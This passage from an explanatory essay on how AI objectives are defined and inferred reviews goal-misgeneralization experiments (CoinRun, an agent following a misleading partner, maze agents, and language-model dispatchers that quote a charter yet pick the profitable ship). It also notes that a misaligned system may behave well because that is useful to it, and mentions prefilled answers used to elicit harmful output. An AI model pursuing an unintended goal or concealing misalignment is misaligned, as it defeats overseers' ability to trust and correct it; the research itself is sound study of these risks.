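We can apply this to the two sluice controllers, which behave identically although one forecasts floods and the other looks up its actions in a stored table. The forecaster represents flood damage and searches for the action that causes the least. The lookup controller has no objective, and the last row of the operator's table, a fixed rule without preferences, literally describes how it works. So on this view, we can use the internals to choose between explanations that complete behaviour leaves open.

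A machine's internals may not be enough to choose between all the objectives that fit its behaviour. A program that picks the action with the highest reward does the same calculation as one that picks the action with the lowest cost, if cost is reward with a minus sign. An engineer would say that both have the same objective, written in two ways. The sign does matter for the operator's objective, because the assistant has to know which outcomes she would welcome. Reading the sign from a machine's internals requires an account of what makes a number stand for something the machine is aiming at.

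In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that such an account would have to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system is not enough, because it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that represents a war may believe that one has begun, or may have the goal of starting one. Chalmers includes simplified versions of these attitudes for systems that may not have minds, such as a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70.

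His thermostat has a goal without searching through options, so it does not meet the definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. So people who agree that objectives are internal may still disagree about which systems have them.

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed different versions of the interpreter's task in the 1970s. Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as having to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about the person, including what happens in the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann's assistant is in the position of Davidson's interpreter. A designer with a network's weights is in the position of Lewis's interpreter, although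 current tools do not let her reliably read an objective from them.

If objectives are internal, a teaching bound over all situations guarantees only the behaviour. The learner could carry out the intended policy by searching for the intended outcome, by searching for a different outcome that requires the same actions, or by looking up each action in a table. To teach the objective itself, the teacher would need to know how the learner builds its policies, as she did when she taught a linear learner its exact weights.

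### The objective as what changes in the world would change

A third approach looks at how behaviour depends on its consequences. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers changed, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not move if the pipe were wider.

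In their example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter now moves the cheese to the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. If it switches to going left, the location of the cheese was among its reasons.

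The mouse would also switch if the ice started to carry it the wrong way 75% of the time. This could mean that it wants the cheese or simply wants to be on the right. To find out which, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

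A system's complete behaviour may or may not include the results of these tests. If the mouse can see that the cheese has moved, its policy already specifies its response, so anyone who knows the whole policy knows the result. But many trained AI systems have a fixed policy and receive no sign that their actions now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but that the training process that produced it is, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. The same applies to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. It operates as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

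So two fixed policies could agree in every situation and still come from processes that aim at different things. On this account, a teaching bound over all situations covers the objective only if they include situations where the consequences of actions change and the system can detect the change. Otherwise, the designer also has to see what the training process would produce under changed consequences.

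The causal account still faces the problem of the planner. To prove that their algorithm finds the right decisions and utilities, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent maximises its expected utility after each change. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese but always took the worst action for that purpose would adapt in exactly the same way as a mouse that wanted cheese and always took the best action.

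MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine a causal model with Dennett's criterion. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, they predict that the agent takes action d in situation s with probability π_β(d | s), proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). The score is

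max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over what the agent really does, and β is the degree of competence that fits its behaviour best. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance, which would settle the sign by assuming that agents are usually better than chance at getting what they want. Every deterministic policy also gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so the team measures goals only over variables that exclude the actions. Both choices are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's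 sense.

Even with these choices, the utility that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not match the reward that shaped the agent. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid followed the best policy for reaching a goal region. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region from one square to four, the agent's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the highest score they found among possible utilities stayed at about 35. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

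### Systems with no single objective

Suppose a sluice controller prevents floods on weekdays and serves the mill at weekends. On the as-if view, we can attribute to it one conditional objective or two alternating ones, whichever is more useful to us. If neither predicts its behaviour much better than chance, we can stop talking about objectives. MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and in their grid experiment, goal-directedness scores fell almost to zero as they made an agent's actions more random.

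On the representational view, we have to look at how the controller works to tell what objective, if any, it has. The same behaviour could come from two objective functions and a switch, a single function that includes the day of the week, or no objective function at all.

On the causal account, the number of objectives depends partly on how we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. When the model includes both components, their algorithm finds two agents. The actor pursues a high prediction from the critic, and the critic pursues accurate predictions. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They warn against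 a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it would suggest that the system has no incentive to influence its environment.

The coarser model may be more useful to a designer who has to predict what the whole system will do. A system without a single internal objective may still push consistently towards one outcome.

### Known behaviour is never complete

In practice, nobody has a system's complete policy. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, and a language model can receive much longer inputs than that. An observer who holds the as-if view therefore still has to choose among objectives that all fit the behaviour she has seen but predict different behaviour on other inputs.

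*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may be pursuing doors or red things, just as the coin agent may have been pursuing the coin or the exit. A defender of the as-if view can say that the agent's objective is whatever best predicts its behaviour across all mazes, but this doesn't establish whether that objective is doors or red things.

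Language models add a further difficulty. With animals, we can usually guess the drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer the beliefs from the actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that with language models we are often unsure of both. And good behaviour may become weaker evidence as systems become more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with a misaligned objective may still behave well because doing so is useful to it. (The same paper describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal.)

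Evidence from inside the system can therefore matter even to someone who thinks that objectives consist only of behaviour. If the maze agent plans by searching for routes to red objects, it will probably go to the red objects when the doors are blue. They can use evidence of the search to predict the agent's behaviour without accepting that the search makes reaching red objects its goal.

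## What trained agents pursue when rival goals come apart

Any finite set of examples is consistent with some rival objective, but this doesn't mean that training will produce a system with a rival objective. Researchers have studied this by training agents in settings where two goals coincide, then separating the goals and recording which one the agents pursue.

### The coin at the end of the level

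The coin-and-exit example simplifies an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained neural networks on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Repeating the training from different random starting points consistently produced the same behaviour.

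The agent's goal might have been to run to the right or to reach the wall, since either would explain this behaviour. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time.

The network's critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. A designer who took these estimates as the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

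How often the agent collected the coin would not have revealed its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### How many separating examples a learner needs

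Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels were like this, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and a larger share helped further.

We can read this as measuring how many separating examples a real learner needs. If "coin" and "exit" are the only candidate goals, a learner that discards every inconsistent rule needs only one. Here, 2% of the 100,000 levels is 2,000, and the agents trained for 200 million steps. Some of those 2,000 levels did not separate the two goals, because an agent that runs to the right picks up any coin in its path.

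A neural network needs more examples because training gradually adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more reward, rather than discarding a rule at the first contradiction. A rival goal can therefore persist as long as it loses little reward. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that runs to the right misses half of those coins, it loses only 1% of the available reward. Encouragingly, such a small loss made a large difference.

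Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer worked in every example.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed the monsters but earned nothing. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to value shields. In longer episodes, it kept favouring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Its training rewards showed that only apples earned points, but a preference for shields had barely lowered its score. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also played without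 monsters and did not make this mistake.

Designers can also train agents more often on the rare examples that separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that selects training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have earned. An agent with the wrong goal does badly in levels that separate the goals, so the adversary usually selects them more often than random sampling would. In one maze task, this approach produced the intended goal when only 1% of the available levels separated the goals. But the adversary can only choose from the available levels, so it doesn't help if none of them separates the goals.

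### An agent that follows a bad guide

An agent that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one with no goal. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

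In the test, the researchers paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe the rewards it had received. It was no longer being trained on those rewards, and it had never met a misleading partner in training. Whenever the partner was present during training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" had led to the same route.

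When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This agent was no longer competent, whereas the one with the anti-expert competently pursued the wrong goal.

Neither this experiment nor CoinRun shows how often training produces a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show the effect, though they found this one in an existing system. They also say their account cannot predict which goal an agent will learn, only that more than one is possible.

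### Predicting the choice from the training history

Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small neural networks to find an object in random 8-by-8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, so there were 12 possible goals, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and 96 on one goal followed by another. They trained further agents in mazes that also contained a worthless object, for a total of 298.

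The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. For example, an agent that had learned to find red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red plus, and its training had not determined which it should prefer.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of that agent's choices. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

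Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to other diamonds. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. These experiments don't support a general rule that such networks favour shape over colour, or the reverse.

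Earlier goals also affected what agents valued later. Agents that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and was slower to value the new feature. An agent that learned to find red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent that had only learned to find red crosses.

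Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. Each object x has a value V(x), the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. With objects A and B in the maze, the agent reaches A first with probability

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1)

where the 1 represents the chance that it reaches neither. Training on a goal g raises the value of g to about 1.43, and other objects change in value according to their similarity to g:

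change in V(x) = (1.43 − V(g)) × sim(x, g) / sim(g, g)

This formula applies if training runs to convergence and the maze contains no worthless object. The similarities come from fitting the model to the agents' choices. A second training stage starts from the values the first stage produced.

For example, suppose an agent trains only on red crosses. With the fitted numbers, a red cross starts at −1.38, a blue cross at −1.19 and a red plus at −1.84. The red cross rises by 2.82 to reach its final value. The blue cross rises by 63% as much and the red plus by 29% as much, so they end at 0.57 and −1.02. If the agent must then choose between these two, the model predicts that it will reach the blue cross first 57% of the time and the red plus first 12% of the time.

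If the agent trains on red diamonds first, red objects become more attractive, so the red cross starts the second stage with a value of −0.04 and has to rise by only 1.47. The blue cross therefore gains much less than before. It ends at −0.79 and the red plus ends at 0.92, so the prediction is now 63% for the red plus and 11% for the blue cross. In the model, both agents finish equally good at finding red crosses, but they make opposite choices between an object that matches only in colour and one that matches only in shape. The agents that Brown and Young trained in these two ways differed in the same direction.

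The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. The table compares its prediction error with that of simpler versions. An error of zero means a perfect prediction.

| Method of prediction | Error on training histories left out of the fit | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
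| Ignoring every stage but the last | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treating all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Scores fitted separately to each agent's choices still leave an error of 0.092. The full model therefore closes more than three quarters of the gap between the error from guessing and the lowest error such scores can achieve. When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs without near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when they left out the chance of reaching neither object.

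An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, because predictions that ignore them are much worse. The order of the goals matters less, but it can change an agent's values considerably when the two goals share a feature.

These results are strong, but they come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. The tests also included green objects, which had never been goals, and two shapes that no agent had encountered in training. The model could predict choices involving these objects because its similarities were fitted partly to other agents' choices among them. It can predict what an agent with a new training history will do in a familiar test, but nobody has shown that it can predict behaviour in a kind of test that no agent has taken.

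### Two motives in a language model

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models acting as dispatchers for trading ships. The model chooses one of five ships for a route, and it can either follow a charter of rules or pick the most profitable ship.

Before teaching the task, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained another copy on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In another version, 164 of these examples (2%) showed a choice that fitted only the opposite motive. The table shows how often each copy followed the motive in its earlier documents when the two motives led to different choices.

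| Motive in the earlier documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples fit only the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples fitted both motives, the earlier documents determined which one the model followed. This supports the idea that developers can shape a model's preferences in advance. But 164 contrary examples were enough to override the documents, so developers who rely on earlier training have to keep even a small number of such examples out of the later data.

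Ordinary conversation with the model would not have revealed the change, because the charter copy discussed and endorsed the charter about as often with the 164 contrary examples as without them.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. On a different model, they raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement without reasoning first, although the tasks still fitted both motives. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason before it answered, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

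Another experiment tested rules that the examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven rules, and this time the examples showed the model following five of them. Reading about all seven made models more likely to follow the other two, but they still did not do so reliably. A model that had read about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

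### Variation between runs

If the same training produced different goals in different runs, a prediction could at best give the probability of each goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals across several runs. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't tell how much of the model's error comes from chance and how much from patterns it misses. They argue that having many similar training histories serves a similar purpose to repeating runs, but comparing similar histories does not measure how much two runs with the same history would differ.

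Small differences in a language model's earlier training can greatly change its behaviour. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. In one test, the prompt gave three sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the pattern answers 4. On tests of this kind, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on standard tests stayed steady throughout.

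Fine-tuning showed the same instability. Wen and colleagues trained saved copies on examples of insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. After the same training, some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer.

These swings occurred within one run, so they don't show how much separate runs would differ, but they do show that a broad description of a model's training may be too coarse to predict how it will generalise. The model's state just before fine-tuning may be more informative. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick one copy that generalised well and one that generalised badly, then gave both the same further training. They then tried to get harmful answers by writing the first words of the answer for the model. The copy that had generalised well resisted 53% of the time, and the other resisted 21% of the time. The tests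 usefully predicted which copy would resist more, but this result rests on very few copies.

### Evidence for and against relying on inductive bias

Those who trust inductive bias can point out that training favoured some of the goals that fitted the data over others. The CoinRun agents repeatedly learned to run to the right, and a model fitted to one-stage agents predicted the choices of two-stage agents fairly well. Friedl and colleagues assume that training favours none of the goals that fit the data, and these results are evidence against that assumption.

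Critics can reply that the agents were often reliably biased towards the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents consistently preferred the position at the end of the level to the coin, and the DistShift agent followed a wall instead of looking for the goal. Whether an agent followed colour or shape depended on the details of the objects, not on what the designers intended. The language-model results also show that a little contrary data or a different training method can undo a preference that designers have deliberately instilled.

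On this evidence, developers have good reason to study inductive bias, but little reason to expect that it will favour the goal they intend.

Another limit is that all the evidence comes from situations in which researchers could separate the goals. Predictions about situations that nobody can stage have to assume that the learner will behave there as it does in the tests, and more experiments of the same kind cannot remove the need for this assumption.

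### Predictions made in advance

A more decisive experiment would test that assumption. One team could study any number of agents, but never in situations that separate the goals in one particular way. For each of many new training histories, the team would then record its prediction of what share of agents would pursue each goal in those situations. A second team would train and test the agents only after the predictions were recorded.

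The second team would need many runs for each history. Even if 30 agents all pursued the same goal, the 95% confidence interval would still include the possibility that up to about 10% of further runs could produce a different one. The forecasts would also have to beat simple guesses, such as predicting that every agent will pursue the last goal it was trained on.

Brown and Young could run a small version of this with their existing data by fitting their model only to tests without green objects, then predicting what the agents did when green objects were present. They would need a way to estimate how similar green is to the other colours without seeing how agents respond to it, perhaps from the network's internals.

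If such forecasts succeeded for many kinds of separation between goals, developers would have some reason to trust them in situations they cannot stage. If the forecasts did no better than guessing, knowing the learner's bias would be of little use in those situations. Even success would not show that the forecasts hold for a system that can tell whether humans are able to correct it, because the second team would always be able to correct the agents it tested.
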